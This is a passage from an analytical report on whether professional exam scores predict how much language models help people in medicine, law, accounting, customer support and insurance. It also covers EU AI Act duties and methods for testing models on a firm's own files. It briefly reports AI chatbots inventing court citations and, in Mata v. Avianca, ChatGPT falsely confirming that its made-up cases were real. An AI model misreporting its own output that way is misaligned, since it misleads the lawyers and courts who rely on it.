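GPT-4's exam scores were the same for both assignments, so no exam score could have predicted a large gain on one and a large loss on the other. A test on similar business cases might have done so. The trial doesn't show how much of a consultant's work resembles the failing case, because the researchers designed that case so that GPT-4 would fail. Current models might well solve it. An analyst who must reconcile a company's accounts with what its managers say does much the same kind of reasoning as the case required.

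### Medical advice for the public

The most direct test of whether exam scores predict usefulness to people comes from medicine. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), 1,298 people in Britain each read one or two of ten scenarios written by doctors, such as a sudden severe headache. They had to name the conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do on a five-point scale from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. They were randomly assigned to use GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3, Cohere's Command R+, or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly an internet search.

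When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the three models, they named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right action less than 44.2% of the time. The control group chose the right action just as often and named a relevant condition more often.

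In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only about two thirds of the conversations, partly because people described their symptoms incompletely. In 16 of 30 conversations that the team read closely, the user's first message left out necessary information. The models also misled some users. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

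People also left out some of the models' correct suggestions when they chose their answers. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. People listed an average of 1.3 conditions, of which 39% were correct, so they were hardly better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions.

Bean and colleagues then selected 236 questions on the same conditions from a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models' scores on these were almost always higher than the scores of people using the models, and the two sets of scores were largely uncorrelated. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20%.

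This is strong evidence against judging how much a model helps people from its exam score, but weaker evidence about using exam scores to choose between models. The 30 pairs of scores the team compared came from only three models in ten scenarios. They mostly show that exam scores on a condition don't predict which scenarios people will struggle with. Three models are too few to show whether people do better with the one that scores highest on the exam.

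The team also replaced the participants with language models that played patients. The simulated patients did better than the human participants, and the two groups' results correlated only weakly. Many work-task benchmarks for customer service use simulated customers, and UNDERWRITE, the insurance test, uses a simulated underwriter. Scores on these tests may overstate how well the agents would do with real people, who forget to mention things and misread the answers.

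A policyholder asking a chatbot whether burst pipes are covered is in much the same position as these participants. A claims adjuster would do better because they know which facts matter, but expertise doesn't guarantee good results with a model. Bean and colleagues cite one study in which doctors with a language model diagnosed only marginally better than doctors without one, and both did worse than the model alone.

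### Who gains the most

Several trials found that weaker workers gained more than stronger ones. In the consulting experiment, GPT-4 raised the performance of the less skilled half by 43% and of the more skilled half by 17% on the product tasks. In *AI Assistance in Legal Analysis*, Choi and Schwarcz (2023) let students use GPT-4 on law school exams, where it helped with simple multiple-choice questions but not with complex essays. The weakest students rose by about 45 percentile points and the best fell by about 20, although the way this effect was measured had acknowledged weaknesses.

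The four legal tasks give only shaky evidence that GPT-4 helped weaker students catch up. Choi and colleagues checked how well a student's grade on one task predicted the grade on another. Among students without GPT-4, one extra grade point on another task went with 0.66 more on the complaint. Among students with GPT-4, it went with only 0.16 more. However, the 0.66 links the complaint to the contract, while the 0.16 links it to the handbook section and the memo. Those last two tasks barely predicted each other even without GPT-4, with values of 0.01 and 0.29, so the weaker link might have appeared even if nobody had used GPT-4. The researchers acknowledge that they had to assume every task predicts the others equally well.

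It is still plausible that models narrow the gap between weaker and stronger workers, because a worker who knows less than the model has more to gain from it. A model with a given exam score can therefore help trainees a lot and senior staff not at all. Employers would learn more by comparing the model's score with their own employees' scores on the same material than with a pass mark.

### Students, short tasks and older models

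Nearly all the legal evidence comes from students. They had less to unlearn than experienced lawyers but also knew less that would help them catch mistakes, so it is hard to say whether practitioners would gain more or less. Court staff who have reviewed hundreds of debt cases, for example, might spot defects quickly without help. The GPT-4 trial paid students a flat amount, which rewarded them for finishing early, whereas lawyers who bill by the hour earn more by taking longer. Schwarcz co-wrote four of the trials described here, and Minnesota students took part in at least three, so the trials are not fully independent of one another.

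The tasks in these experiments were short. The longest in the GPT-4 trial took about four hours and most of the others took far less, whereas professionals needed 18 hours on average to build a financial model in FrontierFinance. A worker on a longer project has more chances to notice a language model's error, but also more time to build on it. None of the trials followed anyone for months, and Schwarcz considers the effect on junior lawyers' long-term development the biggest remaining risk.

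All the models are old by current standards. Stronger models make fewer errors, which should increase the uplift on tasks like the consulting case, but they also leave less for the person to add. On the accounting tasks that a model completed perfectly, people could only have lowered the score, by changing correct answers or describing the problem badly.

In *How AI Can Significantly Improve Legal Work* (Insurance Thought Leadership, 2026), Schwarcz called exam performance "a poor proxy for real-world impact". The trials support him on how much and in what way models help, but none has measured how the benefit varies across many models with different exam scores. The GPT-4 trial took 59 people nearly eight hours each, so testing ten models at that scale would take about 600 people and 4,500 hours, and newer models would probably have replaced all ten before the results appeared.

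## Records of models in use

Records from working firms can show what happens once a firm has bought a tool, trained its staff and started to use it with real customers, which a trial lasting an afternoon can't. But they are harder to interpret, because the firm usually decides who gets the model and often which results to publish.

### Customer support

One of the largest records comes from customer support. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) covers 5,172 agents who answered customers' questions by chat for a large American software company. The tool, which used a model from OpenAI's GPT family, followed each chat and suggested replies that the agent could send, edit or ignore. Because the company introduced the tool in stages, the researchers could compare agents who had it with colleagues who did not yet have it. This removes much of the bias that arises when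 keen workers choose a tool for themselves, although the order in which agents received it could still affect the comparison.

Agents with the tool resolved 15% more issues per hour. The gain was about 30% for less skilled and less experienced agents, and those with two months' experience did as well with the tool as agents with more than six months did without it. The most skilled agents got slightly faster, but the quality of their chats fell a little, and they still followed the suggestions more over time. Some of the gain came from learning, since agents who had been using the tool still worked faster during outages than they had before they got it.

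Professional exam scores would have predicted this result poorly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues finished their first draft within six weeks of GPT-4's launch, so the tool almost certainly ran on an older model, and OpenAI's model of late 2022 had failed the bar exam. The bar exam has little to do with software support, but a buyer who treated professional exams as a general measure of readiness would have waited and missed the gain. A weaker model probably works well enough in support chats because an agent can judge a suggested reply in seconds.

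The Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba ran a stronger test by giving the tool to agents at random. Ni, Wang and colleagues report in *Generative AI in Action* (2026) that agents with the tool worked faster and received higher customer ratings. However, customers came back with the same problem within three days about as often as before. Among the top fifth of agents, ratings fell and repeat contacts rose. Alibaba's agents handle several chats at once, and with the tool the best ones spent longer away from each customer. An insurer that measured only speed and average satisfaction in its call centre would have missed both the lack of improvement in repeat contacts and the decline among its best agents.

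### Accountants

Choi and Xie (2025), in *Human + AI in Accounting*, studied 79 small and mid-sized firms using data from a company that sells AI accounting software. Accountants who used AI increased their weekly client support by 55% and closed the monthly books 7.5 days sooner. They also moved about 8.5% of their time (about three and a half hours of a 40-hour week) from routine data entry to work such as talking to clients and checking quality. Marginal Revolution's *Early evidence on human + Ai in accounting* (2025) reproduces the main results.

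The economics blog Sex, Drugs and Economics (2025) calculates that saving 7.5 days shortens the close by 35%, from 21.6 days to 14.1. It bases this on Choi and Xie's figure of two weeks plus about 7.6 days for a normal close. Choi and Xie describe AI users as closing their books "almost immediately after month-end", but this is true only if the first two weeks don't count, so the 35% figure is safer.

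Both figures compare firms that chose AI with firms that did not. A firm with orderly records is probably more likely to buy such a tool, and would close its books earlier even without it. Choi and Xie recognised this problem and registered an experiment in which about 300 accountants would do tasks such as categorising transactions, some with AI and some without. Until such results confirm the field data, an accounting firm should expect a gain of less than 7.5 days.

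According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, senior accountants in the study stepped in when the software's confidence in an entry dropped. Junior staff were more likely to accept entries the software had flagged as uncertain, so they gained less and some errors may have passed into the books. In customer support, by contrast, the newest workers gained the most. This may be because customers complain within minutes of a useless reply, while a payment recorded in the wrong account can go unnoticed until the audit.

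### Insurers and banks

A company's own report on its chatbot may not measure whether the answers are right. The Dutch insurer Interpolis (2026) reported on Loïs, its website chatbot, which answers questions about insurance, claims and cover. In May 2026 Interpolis showed a speech bubble above the chatbot to some customers but not others. Those who saw the bubble used Loïs more often. The comparison was a sound way to test the bubble's effect on use, but it didn't measure how many of Loïs's answers about cover were correct.

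Companies also choose what to publish. An insurer whose claims tool led to more disputes has little reason to report this. Similarly, some vendors withdrew from the legal product tests before publication. Courts and ombudsmen are more independent, but they see only problems that a customer noticed and pursued.

The best-known ruling on a chatbot's wrong answer was against Air Canada. According to American Banker's *AI use in customer service faces legal challenges that could hit banks*, the airline's chatbot wrongly told a customer booking a trip just after his grandmother's death that he had 90 days to apply for a bereavement discount. A Canadian tribunal found the airline negligent and awarded him about 650 Canadian dollars, plus interest and fees. As Business Law Today explains, it made no difference that the correct rule appeared elsewhere on the website, because a customer can't be expected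 to check one part of a website against another.

American Banker calls the chatbot generative AI, but it may not have been a language model. The lawyer Barry Sookman points out in *moffatt v air canada a misrepresentation by an ai chatbot* (2024) that the airline didn't tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it was. Whether it was a language model probably matters little for an insurer's liability. Sookman also cites an older American case in which a court held the insurer State Farm to a policy renewal made by its computer.

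Complaints about bank chatbots can also be about service rather than wrong answers. In the British Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN 5297356*, two Ulster Bank customers complained about delays and how the bank's chatbot worked. An investigator thought £300 was enough compensation, but the customers disagreed.

Some wrong answers leave no record because no court, regulator or insurer learns of them. In *insurance claims deserve better than an algorithms opinion* (2026), the law firm McGuireWoods describes the risk that a chatbot wrongly tells a policyholder that a loss isn't covered, and the policyholder never files a claim. The firm sells legal advice and so has an interest in the warning, but its reasoning is sound.

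Insurers and banks also receive complaints that contain AI errors. In May 2026, Kifid, the Dutch complaints body for financial services, told insurance advisers that AI helps people draft complaints and organise their information. According to the slides, Adfiz's *Inzichten uit de Kifid-klachtpraktijk* (2026), these complaints can sound convincing but cite the wrong laws and rulings that don't exist. Staff at the insurer then have to check the citations. Kifid doesn't send out any documents written by AI, and it considers the technology too unreliable for a Kifid chatbot.

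### Invented citations in court

Courts provide a much larger record of failures, because judges write about invented cases and publish their decisions. The first prominent example was *Mata v. Avianca*, a lawsuit against an airline in a federal court in New York. One of the plaintiff's lawyers submitted a brief with cases that ChatGPT had made up. When the court questioned the cases, he asked ChatGPT whether they were real, and it answered that they were. On 22 June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel sanctioned two lawyers. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) quotes his remark that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law.'"

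Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, keeps a database of such decisions. The database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists ten fabricated cases in *Mata*. It generally includes a decision only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, so it misses fake citations that nobody noticed.

The total was 712 in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 23 November 2026 it was 2,334. New cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

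Part of this fall may disappear. If the quarterly figures cover the whole database, 944 of the 2,334 decisions date from before 2026. Charlotin had found only 712 by the end of December 2025, so he would have added about 230 older decisions since then, and the counts for recent quarters will probably grow in the same way. But lawyers are also using AI more. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. If more filings involve AI and fewer contain invented cases, the error rate among filings that involve AI is falling faster than the count.

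In the early May 2026 version of Charlotin's database, 28 of the 50 most recent decisions about invented cases involved people representing themselves and 18 involved lawyers. Nine of those lawyers had to pay between $1,000 and $17,200, while the people representing themselves mostly received warnings. The database lists a specialised legal research product as the tool in three of the 50 decisions, so these products do not fully protect lawyers from invented cases.

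The records also include courts and prosecutors. In *Payne v. State*, the supreme court of Georgia found fabricated and misrepresented cases, and the database lists both the prosecutor and the judge as AI users. The court threw out the lower court's order, sent the case back and suspended the prosecutor from appearing before it for six months. In England, a senior prosecutor cited a nonexistent case to the High Court. A Guardian report, quoted in the blog post *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026), traced it to an AI answer that appeared during an internet search. A list of approved tools might not have prevented this, since the prosecutor may not have meant to use a chatbot.

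Insurance litigation has had similar cases. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a federal judge barred a California lawyer from representing the plaintiffs in a Massachusetts insurance coverage dispute after the lawyer relied on fictitious citations in three filings. The lawyer also had to pay the other side's costs, up to $10,000.

### Why exam scores did not foresee these failures

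Multiple-choice bar questions don't test whether a model invents cases, because the model only chooses among the answers given. Essay graders usually give credit for the right rule, whether or not the candidate can name a case that supports it. A model can therefore score 95% on the multiple-choice section and still make up a citation when a lawyer asks for one.

The failures also depended on what people did with the answers. The lawyer in *Mata* asked ChatGPT again instead of searching an ordinary legal database, which would have shown that the cases did not exist. The junior accountants accepted the entry despite a warning from the software. Testing a model on its own does not measure whether its user will check the answer.

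Lawyers can have a financial incentive not to check citations. If a brief has 20 citations and each takes a lawyer five minutes to check at $300 an hour, checking them all costs $500. If the lawyer thinks there is a 1% chance of being caught with an invented case and fined $5,000, the expected fine is only $50. Rare fines may therefore not be enough to make lawyers check, though they have better reasons to, including their duty to the court and their reputation. Many people without lawyers don't know how to look up a case.

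Missing context explains Air Canada's mistake better than a lack of general knowledge does. Its chatbot needed the airline's own rule on bereavement fares, which no public exam covers.

Charlotin himself calls hallucinations "mostly a technical issue" and largely attributes the fall in cases to better models and tools. If he is right, a test of the model could have partly predicted the failures, but only if it asked for citations and checked them, as the Stanford study of legal research tools did. Better models and more checking can both explain the fall, because better models reduce the number of invented cases and checking determines how many of the remaining ones reach a judge.

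### What stands between ability and use

Even a model that does a task well on a benchmark may be of little use if it can't reach the firm's systems. Wan and colleagues give the example of a restaurant host who takes reservations. An older method predicts that AI could save 80% to 100% of the time. Their method, which goes through the job step by step, predicts 0% to 25%, because a chatbot that isn't connected to the booking system can only write text about the waiting list. A claims handler has the same problem when the policy, payment history and repair estimate are in three separate systems.

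Privacy rules are another obstacle. Before an insurer can connect a model to its claims files, it has to decide where the medical records and bank details in those files will go and who can see them.

Firms keep a person involved even when the model is usually right, because they are liable for its mistakes. A Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for wrong information its chatbot gave a customer, and courts hold lawyers responsible for what they file. The amount of checking a firm does can determine whether the model saves any time.

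Suppose an adjuster needs two hours to write a coverage memo. If a model drafts the memos, the adjuster checks each draft and rewrites the bad ones from scratch. For the table, suppose also that the adjuster spots every bad draft.

| Share of drafts that are good | Time to check a draft | Average time per memo | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 30 minutes | 54 minutes | 55% |
| 80% | 90 minutes | 114 minutes | 5% |
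| 95% | 90 minutes | 96 minutes | 20% |

In this example, a model whose drafts are quick to check saves far more time than a better model whose drafts take 90 minutes to check. An insurer might therefore gain more from a tool that links each statement to a page in the file than from a model with a higher exam score.

Staff may also need help to get started. AI World's *Legal AI past the productivity question* (2026) summarises a field study by Chien and Kim of 91 legal aid lawyers, in which lawyers assigned personal support reported better outcomes than the comparison group. These self-reports may partly reflect gratitude for the help. Still, the model was presumably equally good for both groups, so no benchmark score would have predicted the difference.

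### Do firms lag behind, or do benchmarks overstate?

Many professionals now use language models, but for a fairly narrow range of work. Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic's usage data from January 2026 covers only 17.2% of the tasks in the US government's catalogue of occupations, even though a task needs just 15 conversations or five accounts to be included. They found that people make little or no use of models for most of the tasks on which a model could save substantial time.

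One possible explanation is that firms are slow to adopt the technology. Wan and colleagues point out that technologies with many uses have historically spread only as firms developed the skills and ways of working to go with them. Their data give this some support. The estimated time saving is at least a quarter for 73% of the tasks people use Claude for, compared with about 38% of all tasks in the catalogue. The estimates therefore seem to identify the right kind of task, and use could spread to similar tasks as firms connect their systems.

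Benchmarks and estimates may instead exaggerate how much models help people at work. A worker who saved a quarter of the time on half of their tasks would save 12.5% of their working hours if all tasks took equally long. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025) cites a 2024 study of eleven occupations in Denmark in which chatbot users reported saving about 2.8% of their hours, or roughly one hour in a 37-hour week. The accountants in Choi and Xie's study moved 8.5% of their time away from data entry, but their firms had chosen software designed for the job.

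The Danish result is weaker evidence against the larger estimates than it seems. Workers are unreliable judges of their own time savings, and a chatbot that answers questions is a much weaker tool than an agent that can open files and run calculations. The study also describes the models of 2024. Brynjolfsson and colleagues published the final version of their customer support study in 2025, at least two years after the workers had used the tool. Any study long enough to measure lasting effects will be similarly out of date, because firms will have replaced the model by the time the results appear.

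For insurance claims, the first reading is more convincing when the model can do the work but has no access to the files. The second is more convincing when an adjuster has to reread the whole file to trust the answer, because the adjuster would still have to do that if the model were connected to the insurer's systems.

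## What employers and regulators can conclude from a score

The main rules on AI for insurers, banks and lawyers do not treat a model's exam score as proof that it is fit for a job. They apply to a particular system used for a particular purpose, and mostly leave the firm or its supplier to show that the system works well enough.

### High-risk systems under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Its list of high-risk uses has two entries on finance (reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Annex III*). One covers systems that judge a person's creditworthiness or give them a credit score, except systems for detecting financial fraud. The other covers risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, has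 postponed them (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives the date as 2 December 2027.

Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), the insurance entry includes private long-term care insurance, personal pensions and the life cover that often comes with a mortgage, but not motor or home insurance. It also excludes claims management, even in health insurance, because the Commission considers checking a claim a different activity from assessing a risk or setting a price. A patient whose insurer wrongly refuses to pay for an operation may lose far more than one who pays a slightly inflated premium, so whether the entry covers a system is a poor guide to how carefully an insurer should test it.

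The draft is not binding, though ADVANT Nctm's *The Commission's New Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) calls it the main reference for classifying systems. According to William Fry's *High-Risk AI in Financial Services*, a system with a broad purpose counts as high-risk as a whole if one of its intended functions is on the list. A supplier that offers one assistant for answering emails, summarising files and pricing life insurance would therefore have to meet the high-risk requirements for the whole assistant.

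The list covers legal work only where courts or similar bodies use AI to research the law or apply it to a case. A European court that used an assistant like the one in the Los Angeles default judgment trial would probably be using a high-risk system, but a law firm that used a model to review contracts would not. The firm could still be using a high-risk system to manage its staff. One of the Commission's examples is software that assigns client matters to associates according to their billing hours, turnaround times and responsiveness to emails.

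### The evidence the Act requires

The provider of a high-risk system, meaning the company that develops it or sells it under its own name, must test it before sale or first use. The European Commission's *Article 9* requires tests against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's intended purpose. A provider of credit-scoring software might commit, for example, to marking as poor risks no more than 5% of past borrowers who repaid. A CFA result can't replace that figure, because the exam doesn't test whether candidates can predict who will repay a loan.

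In the instructions for use, the provider must also state the system's accuracy and the measures used. The Act sets no pass mark and names no benchmark. Under *Article 15* (Future of Life Institute), the Commission only has to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. The 2026 amendments also require it to request technical standards for high-risk systems without undue delay. If one of those standards specifies a benchmark, a good score could carry some legal weight, because a provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers.

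A bank that turns a general-purpose system into a credit-scoring system can become the provider itself. The original supplier must then hand over technical documents, describe known failures and give access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system. If it has, the bank might have little more than published benchmark scores and would have to produce the rest of the evidence itself.

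The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the duties that firms themselves have when they use a high-risk system. They must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it, monitor how the system performs, and ensure that any input data they control is relevant and representative. Banks and insurers can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules they already have under financial services law. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers* adds that firms using AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance pricing must assess its effects on people's fundamental rights before first using it.

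ADVANT Nctm points out that having a person approve a system's output does not by itself take the system out of the high-risk category. Software that only does preparatory work, such as sorting documents, may be exempt. A firm that relies on human review therefore still has reason to test the system and to measure whether reviewers catch its mistakes.

### Insurance supervisors, bank supervisors and lawyers' regulators

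Uses of AI outside the AI Act's high-risk list are still subject to ordinary insurance law. EIOPA (2025), the EU's supervisor for insurance and pensions, published an opinion on how existing rules apply to AI. William Fry's *Integrating AI Systems* describes it as adding no new requirements. The opinion covers fairness, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy, among other things. DLA Piper (2025) notes that insurers should match their controls to the actual risk and maintain them throughout a system's life. An insurer that uses a model for motor claims should therefore be able to show its supervisor how accurate the model is on those claims, even though the high-risk tests don't apply.

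American state insurance commissioners took a similar approach in a model bulletin that their national association adopted in December 2023. In states that have adopted the bulletin, insurers need a written programme for their AI systems, and examiners can ask insurers how they tested those systems, including ones they bought. In 2025 the commissioners began developing an evaluation tool, a set of questionnaires for examiners.

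In 2011, guidance from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency asked banks to have informed people other than a model's developers challenge the model, and to compare its output with what later happened. The Bank of England's supervisory statement on model risk, in effect since May 2024, also calls for independent validation. These documents suit a model that forecasts loan defaults better than one that drafts credit memos, because no later event proves a memo right or wrong. A bank has to have experts check a sample of memos instead.

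Under the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, how much a lawyer needs to check a model's output depends on the tool and the task. One of the opinion's examples comes close to endorsing a local test. A lawyer who uses a model to summarise many long contracts may not need to read them all if the lawyer has already checked the tool's summaries by hand on a smaller set of documents and found them accurate. The opinion doesn't specify the size of that set.

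### Licensing a person and approving a system

A lawyer who passes the bar exam may take on almost any legal work. Regulators can allow this because they also require a law degree and a character review, and because lawyers have a professional duty to decline work beyond their competence and face the threat of losing their licence. That duty and that threat don't apply to a model, so passing the exam can't justify giving it the same freedom.

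Regulators can assess how a firm uses a language model instead of relying on the model's exam score. In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority authorised Garfield.Law, an English law firm that uses a language model to help businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. The regulator looked at how the firm checked its work, protected confidential information and managed the risk of invented material. The system can't propose case law, the task most likely to produce fake citations, and it needs the client's approval before each step. Named solicitors remain responsible for everything it produces.

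A passing bar exam score would have added little to that decision. A small debt claim mostly requires correct names, dates, sums and deadlines, and the regulator removed one of the main risks by restricting what the system does. Other firms can learn very little about the underlying model from the approval, since the same model without those restrictions would be a different risk.

### Testing a model on the firm's own files

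A firm that wants comparable evidence has to produce it itself. For example, an insurer that wants a model to draft coverage decisions on water damage claims can take a random sample of these claims closed in the past year, remove the decisions, and have the model and some of its own adjusters decide the claims again.

Random sampling alone will turn up few difficult claims, so the insurer should add some that led to disputes or that staff had to reopen. It must then weight the results by how common each type of claim is when it calculates the overall error rate. If the model makes serious errors on 5% of difficult claims and 1% of routine ones, and a tenth of all claims are difficult, the overall rate is 1.4% (0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 1%). Without weighting, a test with equal numbers of each would show 3%.

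Senior adjusters should settle the right answers themselves rather than rely on the original decisions, which can be wrong. The Los Angeles audit, for example, found faults in about 14% of the default judgments the court had granted. The adjusters should also agree beforehand on what counts as a serious error, such as refusing a valid claim or getting the payment wrong by more than $500. Counting serious errors separately avoids the weakness of all-pass scoring, where a formatting slip can fail a document.

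Graders should not know whether the model or a colleague wrote a decision. The insurer can put all the decisions into one template, since some models were recognizable by their style in GDPval. It should also have two people grade some of the same decisions. Experts comparing the same pair of documents in GDPval agreed only 71% of the time. If the insurer's graders disagree that often, a gap of a few points between model and staff means little.

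Testing staff on the same files matters because a firm may misjudge its own accuracy. Licensed accountants averaged about 37% when Mercor tested them on month-end tasks. The insurer would be safer using human graders rather than a model and keeping the results out of personnel files, because the Commission's draft guidelines class systems that evaluate workers' performance as high-risk.

The insurer also needs to know how many errors remain in a model's draft after an adjuster has reviewed it in the time normally available. It can measure how well reviewers catch mistakes by planting errors in copies of closed files. Reviewers who know they are being tested will probably look harder than usual, so the measured catch rate is likely to be somewhat too high. If the results are good, the insurer can give the tool to a random half of its adjusters for a few months and compare the two groups' handling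 times, reopened claims and complaints.

Employers have to repeat the test when the supplier changes the model, because a better average score can hide new mistakes on some kinds of claim. Staff will also have adjusted the instructions to fix the failures they saw on the old files, which makes those files too easy. Keeping back some files that nobody has used for tuning solves this problem. For high-risk systems, Article 9 of the EU AI Act also requires continuous risk management throughout the system's life.

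### How many files are enough

If the insurer checks n randomly chosen files and finds no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors may still be above zero. If that rate is p, the chance of finding none in n files is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is therefore about 1% after 300 files with no serious errors, and about 6% after 50.

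The bound means that a system with an error rate of 1% or more would produce 300 files without an error at most about one time in twenty. The bound rises quickly if the test finds any errors.

| Serious errors found | 95% upper bound from 300 files | Files needed to show a rate below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | about 300 |
| 1 | 1.6% | about 475 |
| 2 | 2.1% | about 630 |

A good system can easily fail such a test. If its true error rate is 0.5%, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 300 files without an error. A test of 630 files that allows two errors gives the same protection against a bad system, and a system with a 0.5% error rate passes it 39% of the time. The insurer should choose the number of files and the number of errors allowed before it sees any results. If it keeps adding files until the bound looks acceptable, the bound no longer has its stated confidence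 level. Article 9 also requires providers to define thresholds beforehand.

The calculation assumes that the graders notice every serious error. If they miss a fifth of them, the upper bound from 300 apparently clean files rises from 1% to 1.25%, and the insurer needs 375 such files to bring it back to 1%. The bound also applies only to claims like those in the sample. A severe winter with many burst pipes will change the mix of claims, so a result from an ordinary year may no longer hold.

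Benchmarks for professional work are often too small to show that a model's error rate is low, even if its score is perfect. A perfect score on the 120 tasks in the private set of Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark would give a 95% upper confidence bound of 2.5% on the error rate. On the five public accounting tasks in GDPval, the bound would be about 45%, using the exact formula because 3/n is inaccurate for very small samples.

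### When the savings cover the mistakes

An acceptable error rate depends on what errors cost. Suppose a task takes an employee one hour at $100 an hour. A model drafts it instead, and a reviewer spends 15 minutes on each draft. 90% of the drafts are right. Reviewers catch 80% of the wrong ones, and someone redoes those tasks from scratch. Each wrong draft they miss costs the firm $5,000.

Review costs $25 per task. The firm redoes 8% of the tasks, which adds an average of $8. Labour costs $33 per task instead of $100, a saving of $67. But 2% of the tasks go out with an error, and these errors cost an average of $100 when spread over all tasks. The firm ends up an average of $33 per task worse off, even though its staff work much faster.

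Small changes in the assumptions reverse the result. The table varies them one at a time. In the last row, staff working without the model make an uncaught $5,000 error on 1% of tasks, including those they redo.

| Assumption changed | Labour saved per task | Added cost of errors per task | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $67 | $100 | −$33 |
| A missed error costs $1,000 | $67 | $20 | +$47 |
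| 95% of drafts are right | $71 | $50 | +$21 |
| Reviewers take 30 minutes and miss a tenth of errors | $41 | $50 | −$9 |
| Staff alone err on 1% of tasks | $67 | $54 | +$13 |

With the original assumptions, the firm breaks even if a missed error costs $3,350, or if staff alone make such errors on about 0.7% of tasks. A firm that has never measured its staff's error rate can't tell whether it is above or below the break-even point.

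A benchmark could at best help estimate one of these numbers, the share of drafts that are right. Raising that share from 90% to 95% turns a loss of $33 into a gain of $21, so a benchmark score that was off by only five points could lead to the wrong decision. The other numbers depend on the firm, and the most uncertain is probably the reviewers' catch rate. In the consulting trial, about 35% of people with GPT-4 got the wrong answer on the case the researchers had designed to make it fail. If reviewers missed 35% of wrong drafts here, the firm would lose about $107 per task.

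The firm can afford an uncaught error on at most 1.34% of tasks, which is the $67 saving divided by $5,000. To show with 95% confidence that the uncaught error rate is below 1.34%, it needs about 225 files to go through the whole process, including review, with no uncaught errors.

The calculation leaves out the price of the model, which is often a few dollars or less but can be much higher. Claude Opus 4.7 cost about $51 per task on Harvey's legal benchmark, whose tasks are much longer than an hour of ordinary claims work, and a charge of that size would consume most of the $67. The saving may also go to the client instead of the firm. Under Opinion 512, American lawyers who bill by the hour may charge only for the time they worked, so writing a memo faster can reduce a law firm's income unless the firm changes how it sets its fees.

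### OpenAI's version of the calculation

Patwardhan and colleagues made a similar estimate for GDPval. The 220 public tasks took professionals an average of 404 minutes each, worth $361 at median wages for their occupations. Expert graders took 109 minutes, worth $86, to assess a model's work. In the simplest scenario, an expert asks the model once, reviews the result, and does the whole task if the result is not good enough. The expected time is M + R + (1 − w) × H, where M is the model's time, R the review time, H the expert's time without help, and w the model's win rate against the professionals.

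For GPT-5, which won 39% of its comparisons, this gives 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. The expert saves 44 of the 404 minutes, or 11%.

| Model | Win rate | Times faster than an expert, model's own working time only | Times faster after review and redoing | Times cheaper after review and redoing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
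| o3 | 35.2% | 161 | 1.08 | 1.13 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 | 1.12 | 1.18 |

The third column alone would badly mislead a buyer. GPT-4o finished its work 327 times as fast as the experts, but using it would have slowed them down, because they would have spent 109 minutes reviewing its work and then had to redo it seven times out of eight. A model as fast as GPT-5 has to win about 28% of the time before it saves any time.

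Current models do much better on this formula. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 wins or ties 84.9% of comparisons. If the model's time is negligible and the review time is unchanged, the expert would finish 2.4 times as fast, and the cost would fall by a factor of 2.6. Even a model that won every comparison would make the expert only 3.7 times as fast, because the review would still take 109 minutes.

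Patwardhan and colleagues also considered letting the expert ask the model again each time its work was not good enough, which raised GPT-5's speedup to 1.39. They think that figure is too low, since experts would improve their instructions after seeing a failure and review later drafts faster. But it may also be too high, because the formula assumes that each new attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. In FinancialAuditBench, failures clustered in certain tasks. If the same is true here, the model is more likely than average to fail again on a task it has already failed, and an expert would do better to stop asking it after one or two attempts.

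More seriously, the estimate assumes that the expert spots all inadequate work. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. Other experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing work as catastrophic, meaning that using it would have been harmful or dangerously wrong. Since GPT-5 lost on 61% of tasks, that is about 1.8% of all its work. If reviewers missed a fifth of the catastrophic work, an average cost of about $15,000 per missed case would cancel GPT-5's saving of about $54 per task. A law firm that missed a filing deadline could easily lose more than that, but a shop that sent out a badly worded notice probably would not.

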